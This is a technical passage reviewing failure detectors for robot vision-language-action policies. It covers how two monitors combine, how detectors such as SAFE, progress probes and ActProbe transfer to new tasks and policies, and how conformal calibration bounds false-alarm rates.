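Independence here means that, among failures, an alarm from one monitor doesn't change the probability of an alarm from the other, and that the same holds among successes. Real monitors often don't meet this condition. The table shows how far the same two monitors could depart from it.

| Overlap between the monitors' alarms | Both: failures caught | Both: successes interrupted | Either: failures caught | Either: successes interrupted |
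|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 70% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Independent | 56% | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| As small as possible | 50% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

If the two monitors' alarms overlap as much as possible, accepting either alarm is no better than using the first monitor alone, and requiring both is no better than using the second alone. Whatever the correlation, the false alarm rate when either alarm is accepted is at most the sum of the two separate rates, which is 20% here.

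Two monitors' alarms can overlap to different degrees in failed and successful rollouts. If an alarm from either monitor is enough, the two should catch different failures but raise false alarms in the same successful rollouts. If both must raise an alarm, they should catch the same failures but raise false alarms in different successful rollouts. FIPER, which requires both of its signals, relies on this second pattern.

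Sentinel's parts, STAC and the VLM, behaved almost as if they were independent. In all four tests, Sentinel's detection and false alarm rates were within 3 percentage points of those calculated from each part's own rates, assuming independence. Near-independence is plausible because STAC uses sampled actions and the VLM uses video.

The two parts of ReAP are more closely related, because the predictor relies on the detector's image representation. Liu and colleagues counted their alarms in one run for each of two policies.

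| Policy | Failures | Caught by both | Caught by the predictor only | Caught by the detector only | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 41 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| π0 | 60 | 38 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Both parts missed the same failure about twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent. Accepting an alarm from either part was still worthwhile. With OpenVLA, this rule caught 62 failures, compared with 41 when both had to raise an alarm, but it interrupted 21 of 75 successful runs instead of 6. With π0, it caught 51 failures instead of 38 and interrupted 3 of 90 successful runs instead of 1. A team combining two monitors can count the same outcomes on its own rollouts before choosing a rule.

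A robot can also use both rules, with a different response for each. With the independent monitors above, it could pause when either raises an alarm and abandon the attempt only when both do. It would pause in 94% of failures and 19% of successes, but abandon 1% of successes. In 38% of failures it would pause without abandoning the attempt, and a person or a slower check would then need to inspect the scene before the arm moves again.

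## How well detectors work on tasks they were not trained on

Researchers have trained detectors on some tasks and tested them on others to see whether a robot can keep its monitor when it is given a new task. Small classifiers trained on both successes and failures often ranked rollouts of held-out tasks almost as well as rollouts of their training tasks, while novelty detectors usually did worse. However, the held-out tasks mostly resembled the training tasks, and the same policy usually performed both.

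### Four meanings of "portable"

Suppose a team trains a detector on a robot that puts mugs on shelves, then uses it on a robot that pours coffee. Calling the detector portable could mean any of four things:

1. It runs on the pouring task without new data or training.
2. It still gives failed rollouts higher scores than successful ones.
3. Its old threshold still interrupts no more successful rollouts than promised.
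4. It still catches the failures that matter for pouring, such as spills.

A detector can meet some of these conditions without the others. A network that takes a VLA's features as input will run on any task the VLA performs, even if its output is useless there. If every score is 0.3 higher on the new task, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a detector using the old threshold may interrupt most of the runs that would have succeeded.

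A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss a whole type of failure. Suppose 90% of failures are dropped cups, which always score higher than successes, and 10% are spills, which always score lower. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold low enough to catch a spill also interrupts every success.

Most tests on held-out tasks report AUROC, which addresses only the second condition. Some report balanced accuracy, which also reflects the threshold.

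### How SAFE works

*SAFE* adds a small classifier to a VLA. At run time, it works in four steps:

1. Each time the VLA predicts an action chunk, the monitor copies the hidden features of the last layer, before the VLA converts them into actions, and combines them into one vector.
2. A network with one or two layers turns this vector into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor adds up these numbers from the start of the rollout, and the sum is the failure score.
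4. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold that varies with time.

If the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 at five successive predictions, the score rises from 0.1 to 2.1. Gu and colleagues call this version SAFE-MLP. In a second version, SAFE-LSTM, a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier features and outputs the score directly.

The classifier learns from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks. People label only whether each rollout succeeded. Training pushes the output towards 1 at every step of a failed rollout and towards 0 at every step of a successful one. Features that indicate failure in many tasks are more useful for this than features that indicate it in only one, so the classifier may learn features that also indicate failure in new tasks. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per prediction.

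SAFE depends on the VLA representing failures of different tasks in similar ways. When Gu and colleagues plotted the features of the VLA π0-FAST in two dimensions, failed rollouts of different tasks ended up in the same region. In one example, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. But when Liu and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's features on the same ten tasks, they found little separation between successes and failures. The two groups used different plotting methods, which may explain some of the difference, but SAFE also worked much better with π0-FAST than with OpenVLA.

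### SAFE's results

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten tabletop tasks, and SimplerEnv, with four tasks on each of two robots. Gu and colleagues randomly held out three LIBERO tasks or one SimplerEnv task and averaged the results over three such splits. The table gives AUROC.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP, training tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks | Mahalanobis distance, training tasks | Mahalanobis distance, held-out tasks |
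|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.675 |

On average, SAFE-MLP lost about 3 points on held-out tasks and the Mahalanobis distance lost 13. Both methods use failure data; the Mahalanobis score here is the distance to successful rollouts minus the distance to failed ones. The difference therefore comes from how each method uses the data.

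Most of SAFE's advantage over the distance score on held-out tasks comes from SimplerEnv, where the distance score fell almost to chance after training on only three tasks. On LIBERO-10 alone, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.757 on held-out tasks and the distance score averaged 0.723, though the distance score did slightly better with two of the three policies. The best of the simpler methods, a nearest-neighbour distance, averaged 0.739 on held-out tasks over all four settings.

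SAFE-MLP's score can only grow during an episode, so the episode-length confound could have inflated its results. However, its AUROC of about 0.73 with OpenVLA and π0 suggests that the effect was small. If failures had run longer in this evaluation, a network that always output 0.5 would have had an AUROC close to 1.

A classifier can also do well on its training tasks by recognising which task the robot is doing. Suppose a robot attempts two tasks equally often and fails 90% of the time at one and 10% at the other. If the evaluation pools the two tasks, a detector that only identifies the task has an AUROC of 0.90. This shortcut doesn't help on a new task, so losing it may explain part of the drop in performance on held-out tasks.

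SAFE's real-robot test avoids this problem. It used 13 tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out three tasks in each of five random splits. SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC, while SAFE-LSTM scored about the same as a nearest-neighbour distance. Gu and colleagues used an existing π0-FAST model without collecting demonstrations for these tasks, which makes the test more realistic than the simulated ones.

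### Estimating progress from the policy's features

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, label each step of a successful demonstration with the share of the time remaining, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates this share from the features of one layer. With *μ* for the average length of a successful run, the failure score at step *t* is

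*s*ₜ = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 100, half the time should remain. If the robot is still trying to grasp the mug and the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the estimate is still 80% at step 200, the score is 0.8. A robot that works faster than average gets a negative score and triggers no alarm.

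The formula includes elapsed time, so if the probe always returned the same number, the monitor's output would depend only on elapsed time. The comparison below has no baseline that uses elapsed time alone, so it doesn't show how much time contributes. But time probably doesn't explain the whole result. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to features from Robometer, a model that estimates task progress from video, and its AUROC was only 0.61 before fine-tuning. The probe on the VLA π0.5 scored 0.93 in that test.

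Using the average duration also makes it harder to apply the monitor to a new task. Suppose the training tasks take 200 steps and the new one takes 400. At step 200, a robot that is exactly on schedule has half its work left, but according to the formula it should have finished, so the score is 0.5. A team can correct this by timing some successful runs of the new task, but then the monitor needs data from that task.

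### Twenty splits of six tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared monitors on six simulated tasks from VLABench, using 600 rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. For the held-out results, they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, in all 20 splits. Rollout AUROC uses the highest score in each rollout. Step AUROC measures how well the scores separate steps after a failure from other steps.

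| Monitor | Rollouts, all six tasks | Rollouts, held-out tasks | Steps, all six tasks | Steps, held-out tasks | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.794 | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.803 | 0.18 ms |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.17 ms |
| Random network distillation, from FIPER | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.850 | 0.557 | 0.25 ms |
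| Action-chunk entropy, from FIPER | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 1.1 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | Not tested | 0.830 | Not tested | 550 ms |

The two novelty detectors lost 21 to 27 AUROC points on rollouts of untrained tasks, because even successful rollouts of those tasks differ from the ones they were trained on. The progress probe also learned only from successes, but its AUROC barely changed, so the lack of failure data doesn't explain the novelty detectors' drop. Estimates of how much of a task remains seem to carry over to new tasks better than measures of similarity to earlier rollouts.

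Action-chunk entropy did better on held-out tasks, but training can't explain this because the score has no network to train. The improvement is probably because the held-out results compare rollouts from three tasks at a time instead of six, so differences between tasks matter less. This change was enough to move one score by 5 points, so the small declines of SAFE-MLP (3.4 points) and the progress probe (0.9 points) are hard to interpret. The 27-point decline of logpZO is too large to explain this way.

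The table only partly supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' summary that their probe matches or exceeds SAFE and Robometer. For whole rollouts, the probe was slightly behind both methods on all six tasks and level with SAFE-MLP on held-out tasks. For individual steps, the measure the summary cites, its AUROC of 0.788 was lower than that of seven of the eleven other monitor variants. At a threshold that interrupted 5% of successes, the probe caught 64% of failures, compared with 77% for SAFE-MLP and 72% for SAFE-LSTM.

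The difference in speed between the probe and SAFE matters little in practice, because both take far less time than the VLA's own prediction. The probe's speed does matter compared with Robometer, which takes 550 milliseconds.

### The same comparison on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the test on six Franka arm tasks, with ten successes and ten failures per task. The table gives the AUROC for individual steps. The second-to-last row is the plain average of the six tasks, and the last row is the average printed in the paper.

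| Task | Probe, trained on task | Probe, task held out | SAFE-MLP, trained on task | SAFE-MLP, task held out | logpZO, trained on task | logpZO, task held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
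| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Plain average | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Printed average | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The printed averages for training tasks don't match the individual task results. They may come from pooling the steps of all six tasks, but the paper describes them as averages across tasks. In a plain average of the task results, logpZO did better than the probe on training tasks, but the probe is well ahead in the printed averages.

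The coffee-bean result is also odd because the probe scored 0.26, far below chance, when its training included the task and 0.84 when it didn't. With 20 rollouts per task, some of this difference could be random variation, but its size may also indicate an error in the table. On the other five tasks, the probe averaged 0.81 when trained on the task and 0.80 when not, so its ranking carried over to new tasks. But if the held-out score for coffee beans were also 0.26, the probe's average would be 0.71, barely ahead of logpZO's 0.69.

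### Learning when a failure begins

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the classifier learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, replace these labels with two training objectives:

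- The highest score in a failed rollout should exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. This requires only one moment of the failed rollout to look bad.
- Within a failed rollout, the average score after the sharpest rise should exceed the average before it. The sharpest rise serves as an estimate of when the failure began.

Like SAFE-LSTM, the detector uses a small recurrent network and the VLA's features. The table gives balanced accuracy at thresholds set on successful rollouts of the training tasks. A lower result on held-out tasks can therefore mean that the detector ranks rollouts less accurately, that the threshold is wrong for those tasks, or both.

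| Test | Hide-and-Seek, training tasks | Hide-and-Seek, held-out tasks | SAFE-MLP, training tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks | logpZO, training tasks | logpZO, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
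| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Hide-and-Seek had the best result on held-out tasks in all five tests. It beat SAFE-MLP by 6 to 12 points on those tasks, while on training tasks it ranged from 3 points behind to 18 points ahead. Among the real cube tasks, SAFE-MLP was nearly perfect on the ones it was trained on but caught fewer failures, or interrupted more successes, on the others, so a test on familiar tasks isn't enough.

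The gap between training and held-out tasks also depends on which tasks the researchers hold out. In the kitchen test, SAFE-MLP scored 9 points higher on held-out tasks than on training tasks, probably because the held-out tasks happened to be easier. On VLABench, both classifiers scored about 15 points lower on held-out tasks, where a nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.70, about the same as Hide-and-Seek.

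Park and colleagues report that, with OpenVLA, their objectives gained 19 points over a baseline that labels every step. That baseline was much weaker than SAFE-MLP, which also labels every step. The gain over SAFE-MLP, also with OpenVLA, was about 4 points, averaged over training and held-out tasks.

### Using only the policy's actions

Internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a classifier may learn details of its training scenes. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two numbers calculated from each action chunk: its disagreement with the previous chunk, which *VLA-FAIL* also uses, and the overall size of its commands. Command size is included because large corrections often precede a failure.

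A recurrent network computes a failure probability from these numbers, the share of the time limit that has passed, and a numerical encoding of the written instruction. ActProbe therefore takes the goal as an input at run time, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a pure action-space detector.

The ActProbe paper tested early prediction by using only the first quarter of each rollout. Over four combinations of policy and benchmark, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.76 on training tasks and 0.74 on held-out ones. SAFE-MLP's average fell from 0.77 to 0.65, a much larger drop than in SAFE's own test. Features that identify failures late in a rollout may transfer to new tasks better than those that predict them early, but the two studies also used different training data, which could explain the difference.

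The table shows how much ActProbe's AUROC on held-out tasks depends on the part of the rollout it covers. The figures for the first quarter differ slightly from the main results because they come from a separate set of experiments.

| Policy and benchmark | First quarter | First half | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
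| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA, and RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen. An AUROC of 0.99 on new tasks does not establish nearly perfect transfer, because elapsed time alone can produce that score when failures run to the time limit, and ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input. The first-quarter results are more informative, but they may also benefit from rollout length if "first quarter" refers to each rollout's own length, because a quarter of a long failure contains more steps than a quarter of a short success.

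The instruction accounts for much of ActProbe's accuracy. In a test on RoboCasa, Huang and colleagues replaced the instruction with one for another task in five task categories, including opening, closing and pick-and-place. They trained a separate detector for each category.

| Instruction given to the detector | Average AUROC | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| From another task in the same category | 0.75 | 0.69 |
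| None | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| From a different category | 0.57 | 0.40 |

ActProbe worked almost as well with a similar instruction as with the correct one, but worse with an unrelated instruction than with none. This suggests it will handle new instructions well if they resemble those in training, and may do badly if they don't. Detectors trained on pick-and-place, turning or opening tasks transferred best to other categories, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the variety of movements in the training tasks.

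### The same detector in different studies

Several studies tested SAFE-MLP on the same policies and benchmarks, and their results differ by more than the usual gap between training and held-out tasks. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, *SAFE* reports an AUROC of 0.90 on training tasks. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.52 for the same policy and benchmark, also without holding out tasks. With OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and Liu and colleagues measured 0.69, although both measured 0.87 with π0.

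Differences in training rollouts, settings or threshold methods could explain this. The researchers in each study were also promoting their own detector, so they may have spent more effort tuning it than tuning SAFE. For a team choosing a monitor, a test with its own policy is therefore a better guide than small differences between published averages.

On VLABench with π0.5, SAFE-MLP had a held-out AUROC of 0.90 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test and a held-out balanced accuracy of 0.64 in Park and colleagues'. The two tests used different tasks and rollouts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they would be expected if the detector still ranked rollouts well and its old threshold no longer fit.

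### Moving a detector to another policy

A new policy may require a bigger change to the monitor than a new task. A detector that reads one VLA's hidden features can't be used on another VLA without changes. Detectors based on actions or camera images can run with another policy, but they won't necessarily rank failures above successes.

Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on rollouts of GR00T and applied it to π0.5 in the same simulated kitchen. ActProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six categories of tasks. They call this well above chance, which is fair for 0.70 but overstated for 0.58. When they used ActProbe to shorten failing rollouts during policy training, they retrained the detector after every policy update.

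*Foresight* uses a world model, a network that predicts the features of future images from recent camera images and the policy's proposed action chunk. It then passes the predicted features to a classifier. Zhang and colleagues shuffled rollouts from all tasks before dividing their data, so their main results don't measure performance on new tasks, but they did test new policies. The first four rows of the table come from real tabletop tasks on a small ReactorX arm. SmolVLA is a compact VLA.

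| Policy in training | Policy in the test | AUROC | AUROC after training on the tested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| π0-FAST | OpenVLA (LIBERO-10) | 0.64 | Not given |

The detector worked well on ACT when trained on π0.5, but barely worked on π0.5 when trained on ACT. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't. In one task, the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. If ACT misses the lion, it may fail, but π0.5 may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained on ACT would treat the missed lion as the start of a failure. A better policy can therefore make an old monitor less accurate by recovering from situations that used to end in failure.

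The last row also has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which seems inconsistent with its AUROC of 0.64, because reaching 0.90 with a fixed threshold requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. *Foresight* uses a threshold that varies with time, so much of its accuracy may come from the timing of the scores or the length of the rollouts instead of the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result from several threshold settings, which inflates the figure.

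ReAP's detector uses only camera images, so it can run with other policies. When Liu and colleagues trained it on rollouts of OpenVLA, late stages of failures from different tasks had similar features, much as in the plot for SAFE. But for their three real tasks, they trained and calibrated each monitor on rollouts of the task it monitored, so those results are not evidence of transfer to new tasks.

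### How new the held-out tasks are

Researchers usually hold out tasks at random from one benchmark. For example, the ten LIBERO tasks share a simulated arm, and many involve picking up household objects and placing them somewhere. A held-out task may therefore combine movements and objects from the training tasks. Testing on such tasks is reasonable for a robot that gets similar new jobs every day, but it is a weak test for a robot that switches from shelving mugs to folding laundry.

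The policy has often already been trained on the tasks held out from the detector. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of each simulated task, including those they later held out. SAFE's LIBERO tests also used policies fine-tuned on that benchmark. According to Gu and colleagues, VLAs succeed in as many as 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but in only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. A policy that wasn't trained on the task may fail in different ways, and its features may be less useful for detecting those failures.

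Pouring coffee beans was the only one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' six real tasks that didn't mainly involve picking up an object and putting it down. SAFE-MLP scored below chance on this task even when trained on it, and SAFE-LSTM scored 0.33 when trained on it and 0.14 when not. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that spilled beans occupy a small part of the image and can result from movements that look normal. More training tasks wouldn't necessarily help with failures like these, because the detector doesn't receive a clear signal.

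The most demanding test used the same policy, GR00T, but changed almost everything else. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe in simulation on a Franka arm, then used it on a Unitree humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton and put it in a dish. They kept the threshold from simulation and counted the detector as correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one.

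| Task | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC with one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

ActProbe was right in only 11 of 24 trials, though the paper presents this as successful transfer because ActProbe did best. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have been right in every failed trial, and one that never did would have been right in every successful trial, so at least one of these monitors would have been right in 12 or more trials.

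## What a calibrated false-alarm rate guarantees on a new task

A team that moves a detector to a new task has to decide whether to keep the old alarm threshold. Many of the detectors described so far set this threshold with conformal prediction, which can guarantee, for example, that at most 5% of successful rollouts trigger an alarm. The guarantee holds only if the new rollouts resemble the ones used for calibration, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches.

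### The threshold from 19 successful rollouts

Suppose a robot completes the mug task 19 times, and the team records the highest failure score in each rollout. They set the threshold at the largest of these 19 scores, so a twentieth successful rollout triggers a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds all the others. If the 20 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The probability of a false alarm on the twentieth is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

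This reasoning works for any failure score. With *n* successful rollouts and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For 99 rollouts and a 5% target, *k* is 95. For 18 rollouts, *k* is 19, which exceeds the number of scores, so the monitor can guarantee 5% only by never raising an alarm. Sentinel's test with a real chair had ten successful rollouts available, so the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

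The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Their 19 rollouts may have had unusually low scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and exceeds 10% with probability 0.90¹⁹, or 14%. To be 95% confident that this threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, the team would need 59 successful rollouts instead of 19.

### A threshold that changes during the rollout

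Because scores change between phases of a task, many monitors use a threshold that varies with time, called a band. To set one, the team averages the scores at each moment across one set of successful rollouts. For each of 19 other successful rollouts, they find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds that average. The largest of these 19 amounts, say 0.15, becomes the margin, which they add to the average at each moment to get the threshold.

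| Phase | Average score in successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Carry | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Place | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.50 now triggers an alarm while the robot is carrying the mug but not while it is grasping it. Each calibration rollout still contributes one number, so the rank argument applies and the 5% false-alarm rate covers the whole rollout. Xu et al. and *SAFE* use such bands, whose width can also vary over time.

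A threshold that successful rollouts exceed at 5% of individual steps gives a much weaker guarantee. If a monitor computes 30 independent scores per rollout, 79% of successful rollouts will exceed it at least once.

### False alarms and missed failures

Conformal prediction controls how often a monitor interrupts successful rollouts, but only a test on failed rollouts can measure how many failures it misses. For example, suppose a monitor ignores the robot and draws one random number per rollout. With its threshold set at the largest of 19 draws, it interrupts 5% of successes. This satisfies the guarantee, but the monitor is useless because it also catches only 5% of failures.

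According to *SAFE*, the monitor can declare a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α when a score leaves the band. With α at 5%, this means that at most 5% of successful rollouts would leave the band. It doesn't mean that a flagged rollout has a 95% probability of failing, because that probability also depends on how often the robot fails.

### A new task can shift every score

Suppose the threshold from the old task is 0.40. On a new task, the objects look less familiar and every score is higher.

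| Task | Highest scores in successes | Highest scores in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| New | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

Every failure on the new task scores higher than every success, so the AUROC is 1.0. But all eight rollouts score above the 0.40 threshold, so the monitor interrupts every success and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.70, it would make no errors. The towel tests by Xu and colleagues had a similar result on a real robot, where some scores flagged every rollout in a changed scene.

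Scores can also shift downwards. If failures on the new task scored between 0.20 and 0.40, the monitor would catch none of them, while its false-alarm rate would look excellent. Missing failures is more dangerous than raising false alarms, because an operator soon notices constant alarms but may take silence as a sign that the robot is working well.

### An average over ten tasks

A team that calibrates a monitor on rollouts from ten equally frequent tasks gets a 5% bound on the false-alarm rate averaged over those tasks. The monitor could still raise alarms on 0.5% of successful rollouts in nine tasks and 45.5% in the tenth, since (9 × 0.5 + 45.5) / 10 = 5. A customer who used the robot only for the tenth task would then see alarms on almost half of its successful rollouts. Setting a separate threshold for each task would prevent this but would require 190 successful rollouts instead of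 19.

The pooled rollouts give no bound for an eleventh task unless the tasks themselves are exchangeable. If the tasks were a random sample from a large collection, the team could take one successful rollout from each of 19 tasks, and the rank argument would give a 5% bound for a rollout of a twentieth. That bound would hold on average over all the tasks that might come next. More rollouts of the same 19 tasks would add little, because they wouldn't show how a new task differs from those 19.

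Even random selection doesn't help if the detector was trained on the calibration tasks, since its scores on those tasks may be unusually good. *SAFE* calibrated its band on tasks the detector had seen in training and tested it on tasks it hadn't, so the target false-alarm rate of 5% wasn't guaranteed on the new tasks.

### A changed policy

Retraining a policy can invalidate the threshold even on the same task. Suppose a new policy moves faster and reaches the mug while the band is still at its approach value of 0.35. An ordinary grasping score of 0.60 then triggers an alarm in every successful rollout.

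A better policy can also change which rollouts count as successes. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 4 of those. The new policy also recovers from 10 fumbled grasps that used to end in failure, but the fumbles still trigger the alarm. It succeeds in 90 attempts, 14 of them with a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 16%.

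### Early warnings from OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) measured both how well a monitor ranked moments before a failure above other moments and how often it raised an alarm. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, and the success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a simple classifier to features from one of OpenVLA's internal layers to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure.

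| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC within failed runs, image partly covered | 0.972 |
| AUROC within failed runs, camera jitter, classifier not refitted | 0.689 |
| AUROC of disagreement between sampled actions, image partly covered | 0.496 |
| Warnings per episode, normal image | 3.32 |
| Warnings per episode, image partly covered | 10.02 |

The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in episodes with a normal image, apparently calculated over individual steps. A warning started after two consecutive scores above the threshold and lasted three steps. Warnings covered 2.63% of the steps, which implies an average of about 380 steps per episode. About 19 of those steps would score above a 95th-percentile threshold, so several warnings per episode are unsurprising, however good the ranking is.

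Some of those warnings may have been correct, because 43 of the 100 normal episodes failed without intervention. But the 3.32 comes from the same episodes that set the threshold, so new episodes could produce more. With the image partly covered, warnings came an average of 182 steps before the recorded failure. The classifier was supposed to recognise only the last 20 steps, so many of these warnings were probably not responses to the failure itself.

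The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high as well. The classifier's training and test episodes shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. When a failed run had no specific error, the researchers used the time limit as the moment of failure, so a classifier could do well on those runs by tracking elapsed time. The AUROC fell to 0.689 under camera jitter, which is a better guide to performance in a new condition, though the tasks and starting positions were still the same.

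The recordings may also contain an error. The policy never failed in 100 episodes with altered image colours but failed 43 times with normal images, and it is hard to see why a colour change would eliminate failures.

### Recalibrating on the new task

The simplest remedy is to collect 19 successful rollouts of the new task and set a new threshold. If the policy succeeds in 30 to 60% of attempts, as *SAFE* reports for VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, this takes roughly 32 to 63 attempts. Someone has to label the attempts and watch the robot during them, since its monitor isn't ready yet.

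Recalibration restores the bound on false alarms but not the detector's ability to score failures higher than successes. If successes and failures have similar scores on the new task, the new threshold will be above most scores in both groups, and the monitor will miss most failures.

A threshold can also adapt while the robot works. One rule raises it by 0.019 after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.001 after each successful rollout without one. These changes balance when one successful rollout in 20 causes a false alarm, so the long-run false-alarm rate must approach 5% as long as the threshold stays within a limited range, even if the scores have shifted.

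The disadvantage is that the robot makes errors while the threshold adjusts. Moving from 0.40 to 0.65, as the shifted task above would require, takes at least 14 false alarms. The rule also needs to know whether an interrupted rollout would have succeeded, so either the robot must continue despite the alarm or a person must judge. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that conformal methods that adapt in this way give only average or long-run guarantees. A long-run guarantee can hold even if the errors all come in the first week.

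### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

A team can also prepare for changes before they happen. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add distractor objects to the scene, change the background or reword the instruction, for example from "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They run the policy again under each change and add the labelled rollouts to the training data, the calibration data or both. The detector is the same type as in *SAFE*.

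The real-robot tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score with the false-alarm target set to 5%. The last column is for a monitor that labels every rollout a failure.

| Policy | No altered scenes | In training only | In calibration only | In both | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
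| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Training on altered scenes helped in all four cases. Calibrating on them without changing the training lowered the F1 score in all four, though only slightly in three. This is probably because successes in altered scenes have higher monitor scores, which raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. The higher threshold is still the right response if the aim is to limit false alarms.

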